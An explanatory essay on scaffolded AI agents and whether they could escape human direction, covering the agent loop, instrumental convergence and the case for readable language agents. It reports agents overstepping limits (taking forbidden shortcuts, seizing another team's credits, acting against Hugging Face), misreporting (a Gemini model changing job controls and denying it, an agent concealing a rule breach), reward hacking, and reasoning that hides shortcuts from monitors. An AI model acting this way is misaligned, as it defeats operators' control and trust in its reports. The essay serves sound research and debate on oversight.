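# Can scaffolded AI systems break away from human direction? The arguments and the evidence on AI agents

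## What a scaffold is and what leaving human direction would mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, then on further exercises. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. By itself, a model cannot open a file, send an email or spend money, and after it completes an answer it does not run again until the next request arrives.

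An AI agent is a model together with software that acts on its answers. That software, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model its inputs, carries out the actions specified in its output, and stores notes. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent's task and limits. Agents went from hobby projects in 2023 to everyday tools in software companies by 2026, and whether they could come to run outside their operators' direction is no longer a hypothetical question.

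There is no agreed definition of "agent". In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues set no cutoff. They call a system more or less agentic depending on how complex its goals and surroundings are, how far it makes its own plans, and whether it acts directly or only advises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent more simply in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Agents work by the same fairly simple mechanism under either definition.

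### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as "run this command and report the output".
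3. If there is a tool request, the scaffold carries it out and adds both the request and the result to the prompt.
4. It sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats.
5. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request in it. Operators can add other stopping rules, for instance a cap on the number of steps, and a user can interrupt.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a README, the page that introduces a software project. Bolin gives only the first tool call and the closing message, but a typical run would go roughly as follows. On the first pass, the model outputs a request to print the README, and the scaffold runs that command and adds the text to the history. On the second pass, the model receives the updated history and outputs a request to list the project's folders. The third request is to open two of the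 main files to find out which parts of the program call which. The fourth is to save a new version of the README with a diagram in it, and the scaffold may hold this request until the user approves, because it changes a file. On the fifth pass, the history includes a line confirming the save, and the model outputs a plain-text message saying that the diagram is in place. The scaffold shows the message to the user and waits. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with that complaint added to the history.

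The model never accessed the disk itself during the five passes. It also carried nothing over from one pass to the next, because Codex sends the history again each time. The record that the scaffold keeps connects the five passes into one piece of work.

### The parts of a scaffold

A tool is any action the scaffold can carry out. The scaffold gives the model a short description of each tool, with its name, purpose and inputs. Codex comes with tools for running commands, updating a plan and searching the web, and users can connect more. The command tool matters most because typed commands can do much of what a person can do at a computer.

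The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one request, including both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, so long jobs overflow the window. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account, describes a service that runs agents for customers. Because nobody can be sure which details a later step will need, the service keeps a complete log outside the context window, and the scaffold can fetch earlier parts from it. The model can also write notes to files and read them back in a later session.

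If the scaffold crashes, a new copy can read that log and resume from the last entry, so the agent's work does not depend on any one running program. Some developers use scripts to keep an agent going when it would otherwise stop, and an ordinary scheduler can start one every morning to check email. Scaffolds can also start subagents, which are additional runs of a model with their own instructions and context windows. Anthropic describes one arrangement in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator built complete applications over several hours, passing written material from one session to the next.

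Permissions determine which actions an agent can take without a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve every action unless the user changes the setting. Codex adds instructions to the prompt that list the folders the agent may write to and explain when it must ask for approval. These instructions work only if the model follows them. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems, whatever the model produces. How much it covers depends on how engineers build it. Codex's sandbox applies to its own command tool, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards. Anthropic stores passwords and access keys outside the sandbox where the model's code runs because it considers it unwise to rely on assumptions about what an improving model can't do with a restricted key.

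### From ReAct to the agents of 2026

The loop in its present form dates back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had mostly studied written reasoning and the choice of actions separately, and ReAct alternated them. In the paper's notation, an agent at step *t* has a context *c*ₜ, which contains all its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything one can write in language. An item from *L*, called a "thought", joins the context and can influence the next choice, but it doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation.

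In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. They put one to six worked examples in its prompt and, for factual questions, gave it three actions: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. ReAct scored 60.9% on checking factual claims, against 56.3% for reasoning alone, but 27.4% against 29.4% on questions that require combining several articles. It beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. One frequent failure was that the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

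It is unclear how much of the gain came from the loop itself. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on tasks like the household game, success came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, that alternating thoughts with actions contributed little, and that even swapping in synonyms affected performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of prompting, but a weaker one for models trained to work in the loop. Yao and colleagues saw an early hint of this difference when they trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs and ReAct went from the worst of the four methods they compared to the best.

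The wider public learned of the idea in spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm, published BabyAGI. Nakajima told Fortune (2023) that he started by imagining a fully autonomous company run by GPT-4. Both programs gave GPT-4 a goal, asked it for a to-do list and then prompted it to work through the items. AutoGPT added web browsing and a memory outside the model.

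In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had so far achieved "nothing, absolutely nothing", with a partial exception for market research, but he predicted that such programs would be much better within weeks. He was glad that people were building them early because, if people were bound to turn models into agents, he thought it was safer to start with weak models and get the warning signs gradually than to start later with a very capable one and face the problem all at once. Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz was answering, thought that dangerous agents would need a grasp of cause and effect, and goals that persist when the system's picture of the world changes. She did not expect either in the 2020s.

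The experiment that drew the most attention was ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that someone had instructed to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets. ChaosGPT was doing what its operator had asked, although the instruction was alarming.

By the end of 2023 most people had given up on these programs, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). GPT-4 could usually write a sensible to-do list but could not stick to it. One reviewer found that BabyAGI endlessly revised the first task instead of moving on to the second. Part of the explanation is that errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes a twenty-step job about 36% of the time; at 99% per step the figure is 82%. Even in 2024, when Toner and colleagues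 asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

The other part of the explanation is training. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a neural network to play a racing game by imitating his own driving. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so the network had hardly any examples of getting back to it. One small drift led to an unfamiliar position, where a second mistake was more likely, and soon the car was off the track. Language models trained mainly to imitate human text had the same weakness, and a long loop gave them many chances to make a first mistake and then compound it.

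The remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model trained this way gets practice at recovering from its own errors. AI companies put more of their training effort into this during 2024, and products that had failed began to work. Early that year, StackBlitz tried to make a tool that builds apps from written descriptions, but found the available models too inaccurate. With the models of mid-2024, it had a product. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks as the major new stage of training in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

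So the agents of 2026 use much the same loop as AutoGPT, but the model inside has been through a great deal of practice at working in one. Some jobs that once fell to the scaffold have disappeared as a result. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as its context window filled, and built resets into the scaffold to prevent it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the habit was gone and the resets were useless. (How much a scaffold still adds is something researchers have measured, and a later section takes it up.)

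Training by score also has a well-known side effect called reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The standard example is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for passing flags along the course, and it learned to skip most of the race and circle over the same flags.

### Three things "autonomous" can mean

People call all of these systems autonomous, and the word covers at least three different things:

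- **Unattended work** is work an agent does within its task and limits without human help.
- **Out-of-scope action** is action outside the task or limits that the operator set or plainly intended.
- **Self-sustaining operation** means that an agent obtains the computing power, money and access it needs to go on running without its operator.

Most published figures concern unattended work. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code runs before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds in early 2026. At the 99.9th percentile, the time nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Running time is separate from task difficulty. An estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do five-hour tasks about half the time refers to tasks that would take a person five hours. Neither quantity measures obedience. An agent that works through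 the night on exactly what its operator asked for is still under that operator's direction. The imagined "CEO-AI" of Toner and colleagues would run a whole business and score highly on all four of their characteristics, but it might still answer to a board.

An agent needs very little ability to act outside its task. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a 2023 essay, relays Dan Neidle's account of asking AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. It then tried to report them to the UK tax authority, which nobody had asked it to do. AutoGPT was among the weakest agents to become well known, and it ran on its user's computer and paid account, so closing the program would have stopped it. Far more capable agents acted outside their task in July 2026, when OpenAI systems under test acted against the company Hugging Face. But even a serious action of this kind does not establish that the agent could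 have kept itself running afterwards.

To sustain itself, an agent would have to secure its own computing. Every pass through the loop needs a computer that holds the model's weights, and somebody has to pay for it. An agent that reaches its model through a company's service stops when the company closes the account. To keep running, it would need either another supplier and the money to pay for it, or its own copy of the weights and hardware able to run them. In 2023 the software executive Amjad Masad proposed making money as the ultimate test for an agent, and Mowshowitz asked how far an agent that passed would be from compounding its gains and seeking power. An agent can earn money and still be under human direction, as when an operator tells it to trade and cover its own server costs but can still call it off.

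Fully leaving human direction therefore requires both out-of-scope action and self-sustaining operation. The agent must do something its operator did not want, and the operator must be unable to stop it by withdrawing the account, the money or the machine. Long unattended work is probably a precondition, since finding hardware and income is itself a long job, but it is far from sufficient.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the related notion of a "rogue deployment", which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place). The word "autonomous"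 lumps these kinds of evidence together. A rogue deployment need not be fully independent, since agents running unnoticed on their developer's own machines would count even though they still relied on the developer for hardware and electricity.

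## The case that scaffolded systems could become independent

The argument that agents could come to run outside anyone's direction has no single author. Its parts come from people who wrote for different purposes and who disagree about a good deal, including what there is to fear. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. A loop turns a text predictor into something that pursues a goal.
2. Better models and better scaffolds lengthen the work that agents can do unattended.
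3. For most goals, more resources and fewer interruptions help.
4. Operators grant agents more access because it pays.
5. The skills an agent needs to run without its operator come with general skill.

If all five premises hold, some agent will eventually have a reason to escape its operator's limits, enough access to try and enough skill to succeed. Premises 1, 2 and 5 are about capability, so tests of what agents can do bear on them directly. Such tests help much less with premise 3, which is about motive, because an agent may never do something it is able to do. Premise 4 is about human choices, and the evidence for it is what companies and their customers do.

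### How a predictor comes to pursue a goal

*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (Beren Millidge, 2023) compares a model inside a scaffold to an ordinary computer. The model is the processor, though it works on pieces of text instead of bits. The context window is the working memory, an outside store of notes is the disk, tools are the drivers that let a processor control a screen or printer, and the scaffold is the program. One model can run any number of programs, and Millidge notes that only some of them are agents. A scaffold that summarises a book chapter by chapter, and then summarises the summaries, calls the model many times without pursuing a goal. So premise 1 is true only of a loop somebody has built around a goal.

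In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), Seth Herd described such a loop in AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which repeatedly check their progress toward their original goal. Herd thought the loop supplied several things that human thinking depends on and a language model lacks on its own, such as a memory of what has happened during the task.

Turning a model into an agent takes very little work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. They concede that a user could turn even this into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal and feeding it the results of each action. If they are right, training models without goals is not enough to prevent people from creating agents. Many more people can also afford to build an agent than to train a model. Millidge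 compares models to chips, which only a few companies can afford to make but almost anyone can program.

In early use, AutoGPT and BabyAGI often drifted instead of working towards a goal, which counts against this premise. After a few days with both, one commenter on Herd's essay concluded that ordinary chats with a model seem coherent partly because the person keeps correcting it. Training on long tasks has since greatly weakened this objection. An agent that tries a fix, reads the error message and tries another is pursuing a goal in the sense the argument needs.

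Whether a scaffolded system has anything like desires is a separate question. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody has shown AI systems to have the beliefs and desires philosophers usually use to explain action. They define an agent as software that can make plans to fit its context in unpredictable surroundings, so their argument doesn't require agents to have beliefs or desires.

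### How long agents can work alone

Millidge expected unreliability to be the main limit. A processor does the same thing every time, so programmers can chain billions of operations together. A request to summarise a text has many acceptable answers of uneven quality, and repeating the request can give a different one. Long chains of such steps would need better models and also layers of error correction, which would fix errors in meaning much as existing codes repair flipped bits. Millidge counted about 100 tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models work in) as one operation, and estimated that GPT-4 performed roughly one operation a second. Its context window of 8,000 tokens made it comparable to a Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. Millidge predicted exponential improvement from this low starting point for at least a few more years.

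Herd pointed out that an agent improves when either the underlying model or the wrapper around it improves. Herd's essay forecast an internet full of such bots within a year, which was too early. Bengio and colleagues reported that even at the start of 2025, the best systems planned well only over a fairly small number of steps. They could match good programmers on software jobs of a few hours, but people still did better on longer ones. Agents have since improved well beyond that level.

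The finding to look for here would be a plateau, where results on long jobs stopped improving while results on short ones kept rising. *Scaffolded LLMs* acknowledges in a note that this could happen, because error correction might use so many resources that these systems stop scaling.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The third premise is that such a system would have a motive to become independent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented it at a conference in March 2008 with a deliberately harmless example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. For similar reasons, it will copy itself to other machines and gather resources.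 *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that copies are insurance, because the loss of any one matters less. Omohundro writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that people at lectures stood up red in the face to dispute the argument, although a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an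 inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

Bostrom also limited his argument in ways that later retellings often omit. His argument that an agent would try to survive assumes that its final goal extends some way into the future. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get or use them, or that has equally strong competitors. An agent that has to rent all its computing power is in a fairly weak position by this standard.

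The core of the instrumental convergence thesis is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps running than if it is shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this tells us little about what agents will do, because they have several goals at once. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Arguments about catastrophe require an agent to seek enough power to disempower humanity, and an agent that pursues power may stop far short of that.

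Suppose that breaking an instruction raises an agent's chance of finishing a task by Δ*p*. If the agent gives weight *V* to finishing the task and weight *C* to following the instruction, it will break the instruction when Δ*p* × *V* > *C*. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect Δ*p* to be above zero for a great many goals, but it implies nothing about *C*, which developers try to raise through training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the step from convergence to serious shutdown resistance needs substantial additional assumptions.

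In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this motive. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade, and varied the conditions over 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 baseline runs (1.9%), and in 37 of 210 runs (17.6%) when the researchers blocked the official procedure. In one task where it was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

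In two further conditions, where policy allowed the shortcut, making it useless cut its use by 7.6 points, so usefulness clearly mattered. An unchanged rate would have counted against premise 3. But telling the agents that the stakes were critical made no difference. In terms of the inequality, they responded to Δ*p* and apparently not to *V*, although the wording may not have changed how much finishing counted. This looks more like an agent running out of permitted ways to finish than a general appetite for resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that usefulness within a task does not establish convergence across different final goals.

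Some of Thorstad's evidence on the other side is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in a chat are a poor guide to what it does when it has tools. In one of the runs above, a Gemini model changed the controls that were due to stop a costly job and then reported that it had left such controls alone.

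### Why operators hand over access

Bengio and colleagues use competition to explain the fourth premise. Companies are racing for a market worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, according to one estimate the researchers cite, and governments fear falling behind militarily. Both pressures favour systems that do more on their own. People are also good at persuading themselves that what benefits them is safe.

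Selection can also work on a smaller scale. *Scaffolded LLMs* describes open-source programmers copying and extending whichever scaffold performs best. A scaffold that does well when told to make as much money as possible directly benefits whoever runs it, so it spreads even if nobody involved wants a dangerous system. The essay adds, more speculatively, that selection actually favors whatever gets people to copy the code, which could include misleading them.

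If operators widened access only as fast as their safeguards improved, that would be evidence against this premise. Some restraint of this kind has occurred. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that buy things autonomously, because an agent that can shop from its owner's bank account can also empty it. Shopping is an easy case, though, because the customer notices the loss. The premise is more plausible where the benefit is immediate and the risk is remote or falls on someone else.

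### Whether the skills come as a package

A system that only predicts protein structures lacks the knowledge to rent a server. Bengio and colleagues argue that general systems are different because learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many fields at once, and the combination can produce abilities that nobody trained for. For example, skill at programming brings some skill at finding weaknesses in software. They expect a sufficiently capable system to be able to use that skill to spread copies of itself and obtain money.

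They also make an exception for narrow systems. A developer could train one, perhaps to a superhuman level, in a field chosen to exclude persuasion and hacking, and be fairly confident that it would not escape by itself. Premise 5 is therefore about general systems, and whether it applies depends partly on what developers build.

Scaffolds may make self-improvement easier. To improve itself by editing its own weights, a model would have to work out what billions of numbers do. The parts of a scaffold are separate and labelled. *Scaffolded LLMs* describes a hypothetical case in which BabyAGI notices that its memory runs on the starter plan of a database service. Changing the plan would not require any understanding of neural networks.

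A skilled agent still needs hardware, and a company can cut off an agent that runs on its models. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that an agent running on an openly available model could not be cut off this way. The premise would look weak if agents kept getting better at programming but still could not open accounts, pay bills and keep machines running. In its analysis of rogue replication, METR has examined how long agents would last if they managed to do these things.

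### Control given away, or goals of the system's own

Millidge's essay is about a new kind of computer and supports only the first two premises. The writers who do warn of danger describe different dangers.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, object to people giving up control. They rank systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code, and the system is in control instead of a person. Programming agents already write and run new code, so on a literal reading they are at the highest level now. The definition in the paper's text is stricter, covering only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, whether these agents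 qualify depends largely on how well the sandbox confines them.

In this account, a system can cause harm without a hostile aim. Errors cascade, steps that are safe individually combine badly, and people trust a system because it is usually right. The paper gives an example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. Mitchell and colleagues mention instrumental convergence only as a comparison. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and would keep agents partly under human control. Their case depends mainly on agents working unattended for long periods with broad access, so it would still hold if premise 3 were false.

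Bengio and colleagues worry that a system may acquire unintended goals in training. A developer may reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing and still get the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. A more capable system with an unintended goal would have an instrumental reason to preserve itself, and the surest way to do that might be to stop depending on people. Training on human writing might also give a system something like a human survival instinct, and some people might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself.

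Mitchell and colleagues would worry about an unsupervised agent even if its goals were harmless. Close supervision would not reassure Bengio and colleagues if the agent had goals of its own, because it would have a reason to hide them. The two papers also differ in their standards of proof. Bengio and colleagues treat the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown and argue from precaution, so evidence that only casts doubt on a premise would not satisfy them.

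Herd shares parts of both worries and adds a simpler one, that people will deliberately give agents hostile goals, as someone did with ChaosGPT. An agent may also lose track of its original goal while pursuing subgoals. In the same essay, though, Herd sees real hope because these systems take their goals in plain English.

### If the motive lasts only as long as the task

The evidence from *Instrumental Choices* supports premise 3 within a single task. If the premise holds only there, the premises lead to out-of-scope action, which could be serious, but not to self-sustaining operation. For example, an agent with a four-hour job has an instrumental reason to avoid being interrupted in the second hour, because that would ruin the job. It may also have a reason to use computing power that its operator never assigned to it. Those reasons end when the job does. Renting its own server and earning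 the money to pay for it would not have helped the agent do the job.

Bostrom replies in a footnote that even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever, because it could always check once more that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. The argument works only if the extra checks use no resources and the agent has nothing better to do. Real agents use time and computing power for every check, and the ordinary loop ends once the model stops requesting tools.

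A more practical way to support the conclusion is to change the task. "Make as much money as possible" and "keep this service running" have no end point, so the motive lasts indefinitely. A scheduler that starts the agent every morning with the previous day's notes has much the same effect. On a job of several months, an unpaid server bill or a closed account becomes an obstacle to the task, so finishing the job starts to depend on keeping the agent running. In all these cases the lasting goal comes from a person, or from a scaffold that a person set up, so the argument depends much more on human choices than on instrumental convergence.

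The remaining possibility, which Bengio and colleagues have in mind, is that training leaves a model with a goal that carries over from one task to the next. A test of short, separate tasks could easily miss such a goal.

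## The case that scaffolding keeps systems readable and directed

If training gives a model a goal, the goal is hard to find because nobody can read it from the billions of numbers in the model's weights. When AutoGPT was new, several writers on AI safety therefore argued that developers should keep the goal out of the weights. The model would only answer questions, while the scaffold held the goal, the memories and the plans in ordinary language. These writers agreed that a loop can turn a text predictor into a system that pursues a goal, but they thought this was one of the safer ways to build such a system.

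The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They describe a "language agent" as a language model plus files of ordinary sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory. The program adds the resident's observations to a running list, has the model score the importance of each entry, and then has it write a plan for the day, which goes on the same list. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing the neighbours. Anyone could find out why by reading the list. The argument holds even if Sam Moore has no real beliefs, as long as he behaves as if he did.

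### The same goal in a file and in the weights

Suppose a company wants an agent to keep its printers stocked with paper and spend at most $200 a month. In one version, the scaffold keeps both instructions in a file and sends them to the model on every pass through the loop. In the other, a developer trains a model on thousands of simulated offices, rewarding it for full printers and penalising it for overspending, and no file mentions printers.

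| What the operator wants to do | Goal in a file | Goal in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the goal is | Open the file and read it | Run the agent in many test offices and infer the goal from its behaviour |
| Lower the limit to $150 | Change one number, which takes effect on the next pass | Train the model again with a new penalty, then retest it |
| Check today's plan | Read the plan that the scaffold saved | Nothing to read, unless the model happens to write its plan out |
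| Add "ask before using a new supplier" | Add a sentence | Add such cases to the training and test whether the lesson carries over |

The file gives the operator's instructions exactly. It doesn't show how the model will interpret them.

### Three problems that plain language might ease

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents reduce three familiar difficulties, one of which is misspecified rewards. In 2017, researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, the operator would write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has enough common sense to tell that flipping a brick isn't stacking it.

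Goals can also generalise wrongly even when the reward is correct. In another experiment, a system learned to open chests with keys in levels that had many chests and few keys. In levels with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect this to instrumental convergence, since a system that can't separate means from ends might come to seek power for its own sake. A language agent told to open chests, by contrast, should collect only the keys it needs.

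The last difficulty is opacity, and here they claim less. The network inside a language agent is as opaque as any other, but they think people can predict what the agent will do from its recorded reasons. People predict their colleagues fairly well from what those colleagues want and believe, even though their colleagues' neurons are opaque too.

They also estimate how much this matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken down the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can plan and act towards a wide range of goals, into a chain of probabilities. Carlsmith gave 0.4 to the claim that AGI which reliably avoids seeking power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI which doesn't, 0.65 to some systems then meeting inputs that set off power-seeking, 0.4 to this growing until it permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 to that being an existential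 catastrophe:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second in their optimistic example, which lowers the risk to about 0.05%. In their cautious example, they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, which gives 1.9%. They reduce the first two numbers because people can state an agent's goals in words. The reduction in the third reflects detection, since a monitor could read an agent's files and stop it. All these reductions are judgements, and the gap between a 200-fold and a fivefold reduction suggests how loose they are. They also include a forecast that developers would mostly choose language agents.

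The estimate covers loss of control but not misuse. Kirk-Giannini repeats this limit in a reply to a critic, Yum, who argues that agents that are easy to direct are also easy for malicious people to direct. ChaosGPT, for example, had a malicious goal that was easy to read.

### Where an agent's agency comes from

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started the team that became METR, reached a similar view in 2023 for different reasons. He worried mainly that heavily optimising a whole system for results can produce a model that behaves well in training while pursuing something else. An agent like AutoGPT takes small steps that people would approve of if they looked, and nobody has to define a measurable target for it. If good scaffolds add ability, developers can also get the same usefulness from a weaker model, which is less likely to be deceptive. Christiano thought such agents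 might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

A related argument from the same period starts from three possible sources of an agent's agency. The model may be imitating a character in its training text, training may have selected for agency because agents score well, or the scaffold may supply it explicitly. In the last case the agent is transparent by construction, because people can read its deliberations and rewrite its goals. But if training has also selected for agency, the system may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts, which makes the text in the scaffold less trustworthy. Developers should therefore use further training to instil honesty and similar virtues, and avoid training whole agents on how well they achieve things in the world.

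Critics told Christiano at the time that developers would train agents with reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, because this would be the fastest way to a working agent, and that more of the planning would move inside the model, out of sight. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference to performance. The critics were closer to what happened, since agents became dependable largely because developers trained models to act over many steps, as the history of AutoGPT's successors shows.

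### The model is no longer a neutral part

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a future model, which they called GPT-10, might have goals of its own and slip them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely because the model is not told that its answers drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. That premise was questionable in 2023 and is plainly out of date now. Codex's prompt lists the model's tools and describes the computer, and developers train models in this kind of agent loop.

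Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples also point to a gap in their argument. They note that models trained on human approval tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is a result of a misspecified reward. Putting such a model in a scaffold doesn't remove the habit. Similarly, an operator's file may contain the words "fix the bug" while the model has learned from thousands of scored exercises that passing the tests earns the reward. Reading the file won't reveal the problem, because the file is correct. One early reader pointed out that Christiano, in earlier work on a similar design, had worried about the security of the underlying model and proposed demanding remedies. The reader asked why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper had no comparable discussion.

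There is now some evidence about the tendencies models bring to a scaffold. *Why do models task game* (2026) reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. Instruction-following alone did not explain the behaviour. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, an agent built from an official tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent identified a clear rule in its instructions and a way to comply, but it broke the rule anyway and concealed this from the user. Stating the rule in plain English, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would want, was not enough to make the agent follow it. However, the violation was discovered because the agent's reasoning was readable.

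Researchers do not yet know why training produces such tendencies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

The view also depended on a model's writing being a fair account of what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of experiments in which a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is (B)", swayed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the models' explanations never mentioned the hint. They tried similar prompts on GPT-4, did not get the same errors, and set the worry aside. The worry returned when reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, spread from late 2024. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that this working can leave out things that influenced the answer.

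Google has since measured how training can make the problem worse. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

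Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So penalizing the reasoning probably made the model stop mentioning them. This effect appeared in a single small run that did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed to the passage and added that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control the content of their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while acting in ways consistent with knowing it was on the real internet.

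### What can still be read

Supporters of the view can fairly reply that developers went against the advice of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who recommended investing in language agents rather than reinforcement learning and warned that investment would go to reinforcement learning if it performed better. The advice holds up quite well, but it isn't a reason to feel safe about the agents that companies sell, because those agents combine a readable scaffold with heavily trained weights.

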